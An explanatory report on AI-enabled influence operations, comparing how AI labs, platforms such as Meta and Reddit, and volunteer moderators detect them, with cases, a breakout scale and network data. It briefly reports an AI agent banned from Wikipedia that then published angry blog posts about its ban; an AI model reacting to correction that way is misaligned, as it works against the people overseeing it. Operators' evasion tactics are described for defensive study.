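# Community moderators as an early warning layer for AI-enabled influence operations

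## Influence operations, AI, and the three places they can be seen

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, state media, domestic political operators and firms that sell the service all run such operations. The basic unit is the persona, an invented identity that an operator gives to an account, such as a nurse, a student or a retired docker. Operators now routinely use AI models to write the personas' posts and make their profile pictures, and sometimes to run the accounts.

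People in three places can notice an AI-enabled influence operation. At an AI lab, investigators can examine how customers use the company's model. On a social media platform, the trust-and-safety team, which writes and enforces rules across the whole service, can examine accounts and the connections between them. In the communities where the posts appear, volunteer members called moderators set and enforce the rules of a single Facebook Group, wiki or subreddit (a forum on Reddit). The companies publish some of their findings in threat-intelligence reports, which describe misuse they found and stopped. Moderators usually publish nothing comparable, so the written record leans towards what companies caught and chose to describe.

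### What counts as an influence operation

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes by people who conceal who they are or what they want. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses a narrower term, coordinated inauthentic behaviour, for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) explains that Meta removes these networks because they are deceptive and coordinated, whatever they post.

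Neither definition requires a false statement. An operation can share only genuine newspaper articles and still qualify, because the deception is about who is sharing them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a simple example in which someone sets up a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens, and all of them push the same political view over a week.

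Spam is different because the spammer wants money or clicks and does not care what anyone believes. But spam accounts can be switched to influence operations. In a chapter of the guidance for investigators collected by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022), Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes Twitter accounts that had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment and then switched, together, to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. People also use political content to make money. During Australia's 2019 election, content farms in Albania, Kosovo and North Macedonia ran nationalist Facebook pages for the advertising revenue. Anyone who looked at either set of accounts at the wrong time would have misclassified them.

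Covert marketing also hides its sponsor, but it sells a product. It overlaps with influence operations in personnel, since in two of the nine operations Anthropic describes, an advertising or marketing firm ran the campaign alongside its ordinary business.

Sincere partisan posting is the hardest to separate from influence operations. Real people repeat slogans, post on the same evening because a campaign asked them to, and join a group only to argue. This is not an influence operation if they are who they seem to be, but operators imitate them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, run from China, that posed as Americans and complained that data centres push up household electricity bills. Many Americans have the same worry, so a moderator cannot tell from a comment's wording whether one of them or an operator wrote it.

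### An invented operation, stage by stage

Suppose a government wants a port city in another country to vote against a naval agreement, and pays a contractor to help. The contractor has three months and four staff, none of them from the city.

The staff first plan whom to persuade and which personas to use. If they draft the plan with a hosted AI model, the lab can see the operation before any other outsider. OpenAI found operators asking ChatGPT to polish internal work reports that covered persona-building, backup accounts and ways to use Facebook's groups and recommendation systems. At this point the platform has nothing to examine, and the moderator of the city's Facebook Group has never come across these people. But no lab can see the planning if the contractor's staff do it on paper or with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing its use.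 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it.

The contractor then asks an AI model for two hundred short comments in the local language, in the voices of a docker's widow, a student and so on, with no trace of a foreign speaker. That request stands out to the lab that runs the model, even though the finished comments may look ordinary to everyone else. The platform and the moderator still have nothing to look at until the comments are posted. But a lab sees only the share of the work that passes through its own model. In the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, ChatGPT had written promotional posts, but the articles they advertised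 came from elsewhere, and many were copied from real academics.

The contractor then needs about forty accounts, and the platform is best placed to spot them because it can compare sign-ups by device, network address and timing. Meta told Canadian legislators, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that it had disabled more than two billion fake accounts in a year and had found over 99% of them before any user reported them. That percentage covers only the fakes Meta found, so it is little guide to how many got through. A contractor can also avoid the sign-up checks by buying accounts that someone else opened long ago. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, and thinks someone was probably storing them to use once they had aged. The lab may see requests for biographies and profile photos. The moderator first sees an account when it asks to join the Group,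 and can see its name, picture and whatever history the profile shows, but not its device or network address.

Once inside, six of the forty accounts write posts, and the rest like and comment on them. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the same division between "creators" and "amplifiers" in an Iranian network. The platform can now use behavioural signals, which are evidence of how accounts act rather than what they say (timing, links, shared infrastructure), and it can follow the accounts into every group they join. The moderator sees only one community but knows it well. If an account posing as a widow puts the ferry terminal on the wrong side of the harbour, a resident would catch the mistake, but a trust-and-safety team on another continent probably would not. Anthropic, an AI lab, says that its visibility ends once an operation is live and that it relies on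 open-source research and data from other companies to learn what happened next.

Real residents then reply, and one asks the widow which school her children went to. The moderator can read the whole exchange and hears from members who find it odd, while the platform can measure how much of the engagement comes from outside the network. The lab may again see some of the operation, because a contractor who automates replies with a hosted model has to send the residents' comments to that model. OpenAI has already caught operators generating replies to real users of Substack, a newsletter service, and Meta found a commercial operation in Israel that had connected an AI model directly to its accounts to mass-produce fitting comments.

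Finally, a local news site runs a story about residents' anger and quotes two of the personas. The claim then spreads under the site's name, and the people sharing it are real. The platform can remove the accounts behind the story, but the story stays up. The moderator sees a trusted member post a link to a familiar outlet. The lab learns of the success only if the contractor's staff ask the model to write it up for the client.

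Removing a network may not stop the people behind it. After Meta took down the Iranian network, its operators soon returned with simpler accounts that did almost nothing but comment.

### What AI changes and what it leaves alone

The biggest change is the lower cost of producing content. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites, with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, to one customer account. The operator used a template to produce what would once have needed a newsroom and a translation desk. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that generative tools can expand the output of propaganda without making it less credible. Personas have also become more consistent. Meta, which found generative AI in every influence network it described in August 2026, reports accounts with matching AI-made photos, videos, biographies and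 research articles. Keeping one invented face consistent across several videos used to take a lot of manual work.

An operator still needs accounts, a way to distribute the material and somebody to read it. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told WPTV's *Evolution not revolution* that "it's new tools to do the same old job". OpenAI compared AI-written posts from a single batch and found that some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. Most of the content Anthropic traced attracted little or no genuine engagement, and the operations with the widest reach were those that had state radio and television broadcasting for them.

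How long that will hold is uncertain. Schroeder and colleagues warn of swarms, groups of AI agents that cooperate and adapt to the people around them. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, treats swarms as a plausible near-future step but adds that gaps in languages and training data may hold back full automation. As of August 2026, Meta had not seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale. A swarm would need accounts like any other operation, but its personas could spend months making friendly conversation in a group before any of them mentioned the naval agreement.

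### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale to describe how far an operation has spread. Nimmo published it in 2020 with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and later described it with more examples in a chapter for Jackson and colleagues. An investigator using the scale asks how many communities have seen the content and how many platforms carry it. A community is a self-defined group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as a Facebook Group or a local paper. Platforms include newspapers, broadcasters and celebrities as well as social media.

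| Category | How far the content has travelled | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that only retweet each other |
| Two | Several platforms with no breakout from the first community, or one platform and several communities | Forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, which real users mostly ignored |
| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream coverage |
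| Four | Uncritical reports in mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Amplification by celebrities, including politicians | The guitarist Roger Waters repeating a false claim about a Syrian rescue group |
| Six | A direct effect on events, policy or diplomacy, or a credible risk of one | The storming of the US Congress on 6 January 2021 |

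Nimmo calls this a measure of potential impact. An operation fails if nobody sees it, but being seen does not necessarily mean it changed any minds. The categories also don't measure audience size. A partisan page with thousands of like-minded followers can sit at Category One. OpenAI placed one operation at the low end of Category Four because regional news outlets in Argentina appear to have run some of its articles, even though its Facebook posts typically drew single-digit engagement.

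Another gap in the scale matters more for research on moderators. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations designed to go viral but works poorly for those that rely on building relationships and settling into communities. If the contractor's forty personas win over one Facebook Group and the referendum is close, the operation may succeed without leaving Category One.

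### When a warning counts as early

An investigation's first signal is the observation or tip that starts it. The signal is an early warning only if it comes early, it is correct, and someone acts on it.

"Early" means before an operation has a real audience. Operations in Categories One and Two roughly fit this definition, except those that have already reached several communities on a single platform. How long an operation has been running is a worse guide, since it can fail for years and then succeed in a day. The forged documents in the table came from Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that drew little notice until a British opposition leader publicly presented one of its leaks before the 2019 election. Nimmo writes that investigators could recognize the operation's involvement because others had catalogued its patterns while it was still failing.

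A warning is right if the accounts are deceptive and work together, even if it doesn't name the sponsor. Jackson and colleagues point out that a mistaken label can silence genuine people, and that a false accusation during an election can shift the debate before the vote. Some false alarms are deliberate. In mass reporting, people coordinate false complaints to get a genuine account or post taken down, and Meta counts this as a security threat in itself. A sudden surge of warnings about one account may therefore be an attack on that account.

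The last test depends on who receives the signal, because a lab can ban a customer and a platform can remove a whole network, but a moderator can only clear one community. In the same collection, João Guilherme Bastos dos Santos suggests that suspending a few specific accounts at the start may matter more than acting against hundreds of thousands later. Nimmo, however, would often keep a Category One or Two operation under observation until its authorship is clear, which makes a warning more reliable but later. He would tell platforms about a Category Three operation but not the public, since publicity could push it to Category Four.

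### Four views on who should give the warning

The views below overlap, and Meta and Anthropic both pass leads to other companies. They differ over where to look for the first signal.

Communities first is the view that members and moderators will notice an impostor soonest because they know what is normal in their own group. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, comes close to this view in practice, since volunteer editors do most of the policing there. Platforms first, represented by Meta, is the view that behaviour and technical traces expose false accounts, however good their writing becomes. Anthropic argues for labs first on the grounds that its investigators can often catch an operation while the operator is still building it. Supporters of shared detection think each observer sees too little alone and should pool indicators, which are shareable traces such as a domain,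 an account name or a posting pattern. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* leans this way in its call for regional monitoring mechanisms.

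## The case for volunteer moderators as the first to notice

The argument that volunteer moderators will notice first depends on their having knowledge that outsiders find hard to acquire. A moderator of r/museum, a subreddit for art, said that art history has a canon, so a sixteenth-century French academic painter nobody has heard of would arouse suspicion. Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, collected this and similar accounts from fifteen Reddit moderators in summer 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Between them, the fifteen ran more than 100 subreddits, the largest with over 32 million members.

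Regulars on r/AskHistorians answer questions in such a settled style that one moderator called it a genre, and AI-written answers felt too formal beside it. On r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, moderators compare a suspicious post with the same person's replies further down, because the writing often differs. Four of the fifteen moderators said that signs they had long used to find spam bots, such as an account's age and history, still helped them find AI-written posts.

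These cues are mostly departures from what is normal in one place. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much those norms can vary. The study surveyed students in Vermont about AI writing and collected the reasons Wikipedia editors gave for labelling text as AI-generated. The students associated AI with neutrality and a lack of emotion, while the editors suspected text that was enthusiastic or promotional. Each group reacted to whatever was out of place in its own setting. So an operator who asks a model for natural-sounding comments has to match each group's norms separately, and someone who has read one group for ten years is well placed to notice when a comment doesn't fit. But the study examined only what made people suspicious, not whether they were right, and newcomers can sound out of place too.

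Moderators can also question users directly, and the r/changemyview team tries to do this before making a decision. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive described watching an account for a while rather than risk banning an innocent person. Members help by reporting what bothers them, and an r/news moderator called members "the first line of defense". The technology news site 404 Media credits Reddit's voting system, and volunteers who generally know their communities, with making the site feel less vulnerable to AI spam than other platforms.

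### From a new post to a ban

On Reddit, a new post first goes through AutoModerator, a program that applies rules the subreddit's moderators have written. One rule might remove anything from an account less than a week old, and another might hold posts that link to a particular website until a person has read them. Many subreddits also require a minimum amount of karma, the points an account earns when other users vote for what it posts. Held posts go into a queue, along with posts that members have reported.

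A moderator reads a queued post in its thread and may then open the account's profile to see how old it is, where else it posts and whether its style has suddenly changed. Moderators can leave notes on an account, so whoever handles a second odd post a month later will know about the first. Six of the moderators Lloyd and colleagues interviewed also pasted suspect text into AI-detection tools, though they generally considered the results unreliable.

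The moderator can then approve the post, remove it, message the poster or ban the account. A ban applies only to that subreddit, so the account can keep posting in others.

Operators can prepare for most of these checks. For example, they can meet a karma minimum by having programs post harmless comments until the account has enough points, a practice moderators call karma-farming.

Facebook Groups let administrators do more of the checking before someone joins. They can require approval for every new member and ask applicants questions, which in a neighbourhood group might include the name of the nearest school. After that, the tools resemble Reddit's, and administrators can hold posts for approval and receive reports from members. Facebook also requires people to use the name they go by in everyday life, so a persona there needs a plausible face, some friends and a past.

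Wikipedia differs most from the other platforms because nearly every edit stays public and volunteers can investigate who is behind an account. An editor who suspects someone of secretly running extra accounts, called sockpuppets, opens a public case. The editor names the accounts and links to edits that suggest a single author, such as the same odd phrase in the same few articles. If that evidence is good enough, a checkuser, one of a small group of vetted volunteers, can compare the accounts' IP addresses and browser details. An administrator can then block the accounts that match. On Reddit and Facebook, only employees can make this kind of technical comparison.

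### What moderators cannot see

The r/news moderator described three levels of information: what every user can see, what moderators can see inside their own subreddits, and what Reddit's staff can see, which is "much more sophisticated than what we have". Moderators cannot see an account's IP address or device, who voted for a post, or what the account does in private communities and on other platforms. If the contractor in the port city ran all forty accounts from one phone, they would still look like forty separate people to the moderator. When bots using ChatGPT flooded r/AskHistorians, its moderators had to ask Reddit's staff to stop them.

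Volunteers have also lost some information that used to be public. In mid-2023 Reddit began charging for heavy use of its API, which outside programs use to read the site. It also cut off Pushshift, an archive that let anyone search years of posts by account or link, and later restored access only for moderators it approved. In June 2025 Reddit began letting users hide posts and comments from their profiles. Moderators can still see a user's full profile for 28 days after the user takes part in their subreddit, but ordinary members see only what the user has left visible.

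These changes probably hurt members and amateur investigators more than moderators. That matters for early warning because some of the best-known catches on Reddit depended on people who searched across the whole site.

### Rules about AI

Lloyd and colleagues also gathered the written rules of 87,596 English-language subreddits in 2023. Only 4% had a rule about AI, but among the largest 1% the share was 20%. *AI Rules?* (2024) reports that communities, especially those with more subscribers, were changing their rules in response to generative AI. About 55% of the AI rules banned AI content outright, and about 11% treated it as low effort.

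Creative subreddits have adopted opposing rules on AI images. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes some that ban them and others that set quotas, such as one AI-generated post per user per week. r/aianimeart accepts only AI images, and r/aiArt forbids members to question whether an image came from an AI tool.

A ban makes detection easier in one respect, because members know what to report and moderators can act without first proving that anyone meant to deceive. Seven of the fifteen moderators said that AI content became less common after their communities adopted rules. But a moderator of r/explainlikeimfive remarked, "Bots obviously don't read rules," and the people who stopped were presumably those who had read them.

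A ban on AI content also treats a member who used ChatGPT to tidy up their English the same as an operator running ten personas. The moderator removes both posts for the same reason and may never learn which one came from the operator. In a subreddit that welcomes AI content, signs of AI use don't help the moderator spot an operator.

### Wikipedia's clean-up effort

English Wikipedia has a project for finding AI-generated text, WikiProject AI Cleanup. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* traces it to a few editors who had noticed unnatural writing in articles. Xataka On's *Wikipedia Is Filling Up So Much With AI-Generated Content* reports that a 2,000-word article about Amberlisihar, an Ottoman fort that never existed, appeared in January 2023, and nobody caught it until December.

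Wikipedia editors normally discuss an article at length before deleting it, which is too slow for text that takes seconds to produce. In 2025 they therefore let administrators delete some AI-written articles at once. According to Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, one of the conditions is leftover chatbot text, such as "Here is your article about…", which suggests that the submitter never read the article. Another is an invented or absurd source, such as a paper on a beetle species in an article on computer science.

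Moderators who check sources can find problems even when the prose looks normal. Wiki Education, which supports people who edit Wikipedia as part of a course, used the detection tool Pangram to find articles that its participants had probably written with AI. Its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* says that in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. Staff also spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the editors had probably spent creating them. The same check would expose an operator who attaches a respectable citation to a false claim, but not one who merely cites sources selectively.

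Morgenstern and colleagues counted the warning labels that editors put on suspected AI text between October 2024 and September 2026. They found 11,882 labels from 797 editors, three of whom placed about 70% of them. The work has since spread to more people, with the most active editor's share of the monthly total falling from 53% in June 2026 to 25% in September as the number of people placing labels rose from 128 to 163. Still, a warning system that has depended so heavily on three volunteers could weaken quickly if they got tired or fell ill.

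The editors also explain their labels less. They typically cited five features of the text in January 2026 and two by August. Many labels now give only a link to the noticeboard where the project's editors coordinate. This lets editors share suspicions efficiently, but it is less useful to a platform or lab investigator, who would want to know what was wrong with the text before connecting it to anything else.

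Other language editions have developed their own policies, and *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes that development as uneven. German Wikipedia, for example, has considered banning AI outright. An operator may therefore find it easier to plant text in some languages than in others.

The clean-up project looks for bad text, regardless of who wrote it or why. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes how editors caught and banned an AI agent that had been writing articles on subjects such as Long Bets and scalable oversight. The agent then published angry blog posts about the ban. The episode shows that volunteers can spot an automated contributor, but it was not an influence operation.

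### Catches of covert marketing

Covert marketing is a recurring problem for communities. In May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026), they had concluded that companies selling these products were posting in the subreddit so that AI chatbots would pick up the posts and repeat them. Jacobs notes in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* that the aim was to shape what chatbots tell people as well as to sell to the subreddit's members.

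The moderators also complained that AI use was flooding the subreddit, so AI may have written some of the posts as well as being their target. The evidence comes from the moderators themselves, and neither report gives the number of accounts involved. The moderators' remedy also silenced genuine members who wanted to discuss the same drugs.

A moderator of r/CryptoCurrency told Lloyd and colleagues about a similar trick, in which promoters used AI to write what looked like an ordinary user's research into a coin.

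In a case closer to politics, Wikipedia editors suspected a group of 26 sockpuppets of paid editing, and Wikipedia banned the accounts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, later linked the network to a contractor working for Portland, a London public relations firm. The Jerusalem Post reports that in October 2019 the network removed all mention of a court case against two Qatari billionaires from the page about their business. Nobody has reported that the network used AI.

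The editors correctly identified a deceptive network without knowing who was paying for it. But the edits made by such networks are easy to miss. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli explains that small changes make a narrative credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable".

### Catches of state-linked operations

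The best evidence that volunteer moderators notice influence operations first comes from an Iranian operation on Reddit. Moderator Alex Brown and a few others noticed accounts posting divisive political stories from obscure news sites. Engadget's *Reddit moderators spotted Iranian fake news campaign months ago* (2018), which relays reporting by NBC News, says the group traced the sites to Iran through website identification data and IP addresses. The IP addresses were presumably those of the websites, since Reddit does not give moderators its users' addresses. The group contacted Reddit more than two dozen times, starting in July 2017, and got no answer.

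In August 2018 the cybersecurity company FireEye published evidence of the operation across several platforms, as The Washington Times (2018) reported. Facebook took down 652 pages and Twitter suspended 284 accounts. Business Insider then found that Reddit users had shared thousands of links to six of the sites, though some of those users may have been genuine. Reddit's own investigation uncovered 143 accounts, according to Gizmodo.

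The volunteers therefore raised the alarm about thirteen months before the public exposure. Their earliest messages may have been vaguer, because the "clear evidence" Brown described to NBC was in a report sent only eight days before. Josh Russell, who worked with Brown, also listed the accounts and subreddits that had shared the sites most. Reddit has since made that kind of search harder for outsiders. None of the coverage mentions AI.

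Ordinary users made the next catch in September 2018, when they discovered that accounts posting in r/The_Donald, a large pro-Trump subreddit, were using a link shortener to disguise articles from USA Really, a Russian site. Reddit later banned USA Really and two other sites across the whole platform. Gizmodo reports that the users' viral post described thousands of shares and upvotes over several years. *RT and R/The_Donald*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, counted more than 500 articles from USA Really and a related site over the past year, only two of which got more than 1,000 upvotes. The deception was real, but its audience was modest, and again there is no mention of AI.

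The same subreddit welcomed links to RT, a broadcaster that the Russian state funds openly. The twenty most popular links drew over 132,000 upvotes in a year. RT's posts were not covert, so they fall outside the definition of an influence operation. But their popularity suggests a limit to what moderators can detect through local knowledge, since a persona that tells a community what it already believes will not seem out of place.

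Moderators can also remove an operation's posts without recognising the operation. This happened with Secondary Infektion, the Russian operation that leaked British documents before the 2019 election. SlashGear's *Reddit Discloses Possible Russian Campaign, Bans Dozens Of Accounts* reports that moderators or Reddit's own systems had already taken down most of the accounts' posts. Those removals protected the communities, but Reddit connected the accounts only after it investigated a report of suspect accounts.

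Wikipedia is a less certain case. *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, examined already blocked accounts that had edited the English Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian war. The accounts seemed to divide similar edits among themselves to avoid detection. The Signpost (2022), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, counts 86 accounts and describes the findings as "suggestions" of coordination. Wikipedia blocked the accounts before the research, but the blocks do not show that anyone had recognised a state-linked operation.

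### The lack of confirmed AI-enabled cases

There is no publicly confirmed case in which a volunteer moderator was the first to expose an AI-enabled political operation.

The nearest example is Matryoshka, a Russian operation that invents news reports and asks journalists to check them. antibot4navalny, a Russian collective that has tracked bots on X since 2018, named the operation. VIGINUM, the French agency responsible for detecting foreign digital interference, confirmed the campaign in *Matriochka* (2024). It counted at least 90 separate efforts since September 2023, aimed at more than 500 accounts on X. The operation's own accounts had digitally generated profile photos, but people probably ran them by hand, since there were mistakes such as pasting in another account's text.

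AI became more prominent when Matryoshka reached Bluesky, a rival to X. The Insider's *Russian disinfo network "Matryoshka" is migrating to Bluesky* describes videos that open with a real professor or student. The speaker then disappears from view while what sounds like the same voice argues against Western support for Ukraine. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, was one of the first to notice the videos. The news agency AFP used antibot4navalny's data to find about 50 Matryoshka posts on Bluesky, according to an AFP report carried by Courthouse News.

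So people outside the platforms and labs clearly can spot an AI-enabled operation early. But these were experienced investigators searching a whole platform, not moderators who knew one community. Matryoshka was also unusually easy to notice because its operators wanted fact-checkers to see the posts and spread the claims by debunking them. Operators whose persona has settled quietly into a Facebook Group are not seeking that attention.

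The operation has since found a way to defeat checks on an account's history. In May 2026, The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* reported that the campaign was hijacking real people's accounts. One owner, who described their account as "rather vanilla", had mostly used it to post their own stories, so anyone who checked the profile would have found a genuine person.

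Moderators say they have encountered AI-enabled operations. The r/news moderator told Lloyd and colleagues about "a highly sophisticated deployment" to sway a narrative, which used accounts that had built up karma through automated comments. A former r/Ukraine moderator, quoted in Stan Ventures' *AI Slop Is Ruining Reddit for Everyone, Say Moderators*, said facing AI-powered disinformation was "like one guy standing in a field against a tidal wave". Neither description includes a date, the number of accounts involved or a sponsor, and no platform or outside investigator has publicly confirmed either operation.

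Moderators may have caught more than anyone knows, because they remove posts without publishing anything and, as with Secondary Infektion, may not realise what they have removed. They may also be missing a great deal. The r/news moderator said in 2023 that "there has to be a lot that we're missing", and the moderators of r/changemyview did not know that University of Zurich researchers had been running AI accounts in their subreddit until the researchers told them (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*).

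The communities-first view also assumes that moderators want to find the operators. *Pro-Putin Disinformation Warriors Take War of Aggression to Reddit*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, describes several subreddits where people with an anti-Ukraine agenda had apparently taken over the moderator teams. One had 781,000 members, and its moderators left up pro-Russian falsehoods on a popular post. If a member of such a subreddit reports a suspicious persona, the report goes to people who may be on the operator's side, and only the platform can overrule them.

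## The case for leaving detection to platforms

Moderators won't report an operation they are running themselves. Operators have moderated their own communities on Facebook as well as Reddit. The influence networks that Meta described in August 2026 included five Facebook Groups that the operators controlled.

AI also strengthens Meta's case for judging behaviour instead of content. A model can get the wording right, but someone still has to register the forty accounts, run them from devices and direct them at the same target. Meta argues that the traces this leaves are difficult to hide completely, even with AI.

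Judging behaviour also means the platform doesn't have to rule on opinions. For example, it can identify an influence operator among the many people complaining about electricity bills because only the operator posts from six accounts on one phone.

Some of the platforms' critics recommend the same method. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports the latest in a series of tests by a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, and recommends detection based on timing, relationships between accounts and coordinated activity.

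But communities and labs can leave detection to platforms only if the method works early and catches most operations.

### From one suspicious account to a whole network

An investigation usually starts with a few suspicious accounts and works outwards, looking for others connected to them.

One kind of connection between accounts is shared infrastructure, such as a device. Meta removed a scam network of more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and Pages that appeared to be spread across many countries, but a small number of devices were connected to a disproportionate share of the accounts. The scammers wanted gift cards, but checking for shared devices also works on influence operations. Two hundred accounts on one device are very hard to explain innocently, though two may just belong to a couple sharing a tablet.

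Timing can also connect accounts. In a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria, one cluster of accounts posted identical messages in very quick succession. The operators of a Russian network aimed at Hungary's 2026 election renamed a set of dormant Pages at the same time, just before their campaign began.

Investigators also look at shared content, but they don't need to decide whether it is true. They can check whether several accounts keep promoting the same obscure website or carry the same odd mark. The gift-card scammers put coded strings in their captions, which Meta thinks were for tracking the campaign, and these strings also linked the posts to each other.

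An invented example shows how much a platform gains from seeing every community at once. Suppose each account shares 20 different links from a pool of 2,000. If two accounts choose independently, each link from one has a 1% chance of appearing in the other's list. Such pairs have 0.2 links in common on average, and most have none. A pair with 12 links in common has 60 times the overlap expected by chance.

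The threshold has to be high because platforms are so large. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and hundreds of millions of those pairs would share three links by chance, more than investigators could ever check. Twelve shared links would almost never occur by chance, even among 500 billion pairs.

If each account placed a random tenth of its posts in the port city's Facebook Group, the moderator would see a match only when both copies of a link landed there, which would happen one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). The moderator would see an average of 0.12 of the 12 matches, and about eight times out of nine would see none.

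A moderator has a better chance against a careless operator. The contractor's forty accounts form 780 pairs. If every pair overlapped this much and scattered its posts in the same way, the moderator could expect about 94 matching pairs among some 80 posts. But the contractor can prevent these matches by never sending the same link to the same Group twice, and the platform would still see the full overlap.

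Supporters of the same party share many of the same newspaper articles, so links shared by several accounts are much better evidence of an influence operation when they lead to a site that hardly anyone reads. Even then, the accounts may belong to campaign volunteers working from one list.

Before the platform acts, people therefore need to check whether the cluster's account holders are who they seem to be and look for ties to earlier operations. For example, Meta traced one network to Russians, some of whom had suspected past ties to the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm that closed in 2023. The platform then removes the whole network, including its advertisements, and watches for attempts to return.

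### What Meta found in 2026

All of Meta's August 2026 cases involved generative AI, with uses ranging from profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. Meta nevertheless concluded that its behavioural methods still worked.

The network with the most followers was the commercial operation in Israel, which Meta thinks was working for several clients. It had 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts, and about 248,000 accounts followed it on Instagram. The operators used a method they called "Mother-Child", in which the main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations or activists, and automated accounts commented on their posts to increase their reach. The network attacked candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections and used a small cluster of bots to target New York City's mayoral race.

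Some of the accounts posted in local Facebook Groups, so moderators had a chance to notice them. But each comment was written to fit the post above it. The platform could more easily see anything odd about an account because it has the account's full comment history, which moderators lack.

Meta gives the following details for the nine networks it describes separately from its account of Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation.

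| Origin | Main audience | Facebook Page followers | Instagram followers | How Meta found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain | France and seven African countries | 184,200 | 5,400 | Not stated |
| Israel | Eight countries, including France and the UK | 32,500 | 248,000 | Meta investigation in the region |
| Iran | Nigeria, South Africa and three other African countries | 12,800 | 4,200 | Not stated |
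| Russia | Hungary | 15,200 | Not given | Meta investigation |
| Russia | Western countries, mainly France | 200 | 200 | Information from OpenAI |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | The US and several European countries | Not given | 500 | Not stated |
| Russia | Parts of Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 64,600 | Not given | Not stated |
| Iran | Azerbaijan | 23,600 | 77,200 | Not stated |
| Iran | The US | Not given | 79,400 | Meta investigation |

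Meta does not credit a Group administrator with finding any of these nine networks, but an administrator may still have reported one. Meta doesn't explain how five of the investigations began, and a moderator's complaint could have contributed to an automated alert without anyone recording it as the first signal.

Five of the networks had more than 60,000 followers by the time Meta removed them, so these detections don't look like early warnings. The counts may exaggerate the audience, since they measure accounts rather than people, and a business that sells fake engagement may have supplied some of its own followers. But the network run from France and Spain set out to attract real people. It ran patriotic advertisements with no political message, then began slipping political posts into its followers' feeds. Meta linked it to freelancers who were probably working for Russians.

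Meta removed the network aimed at Hungary before the election. But it doesn't give start dates for any of the nine networks, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took.

Meta has reported on Doppelganger since 2022. By late 2024 the operation was trying to place large numbers of crude advertisements, usually a little text over an image. Meta says its automated systems typically block these before anyone sees them. The activity stopped in late January 2026, resumed in March with advertisements aimed at Hungary, and returned to its usual French and German targets in late May.

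The organisations behind Doppelganger started smaller campaigns with different methods. ANO Dialog, which is linked to the Russian state, used 51 accounts and Pages to support a party in Armenia's June 2026 election. The campaign promoted genuine news articles and used AI-made personas, including a 25-year-old called Ani who supposedly split her time between Berlin and Yerevan. About 9,600 accounts followed its Facebook Pages, and about 10,400 followed its Instagram accounts.

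Meta argues that constant pressure makes these campaigns less effective. But by its own account, the Armenian campaign built an audience, which the original Doppelganger did not. Pressure may have pushed the operators towards more effective tactics.

Meta wasn't always the first to notice these newer campaigns either. One of them ran opinion surveys in Moldova under the name of an invented research institute, which GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, had already exposed.

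### Accounts with no behaviour to judge

Accounts that do nothing are hard to detect from behaviour. Meta acknowledges that the 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan showed none of the behavioural signals its conventional systems rely on. It found them partly through traces left at registration and partly through their names. A program had apparently strung Hindi letters together without regard for the language, producing names that Meta compares to "SSSSS KKKKK".

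Meta found its largest reported stock of fake accounts partly because of a mistake in the accounts' names. Any Hindi speaker would have noticed the mistake, and any current AI model could easily have prevented it by supplying better names.

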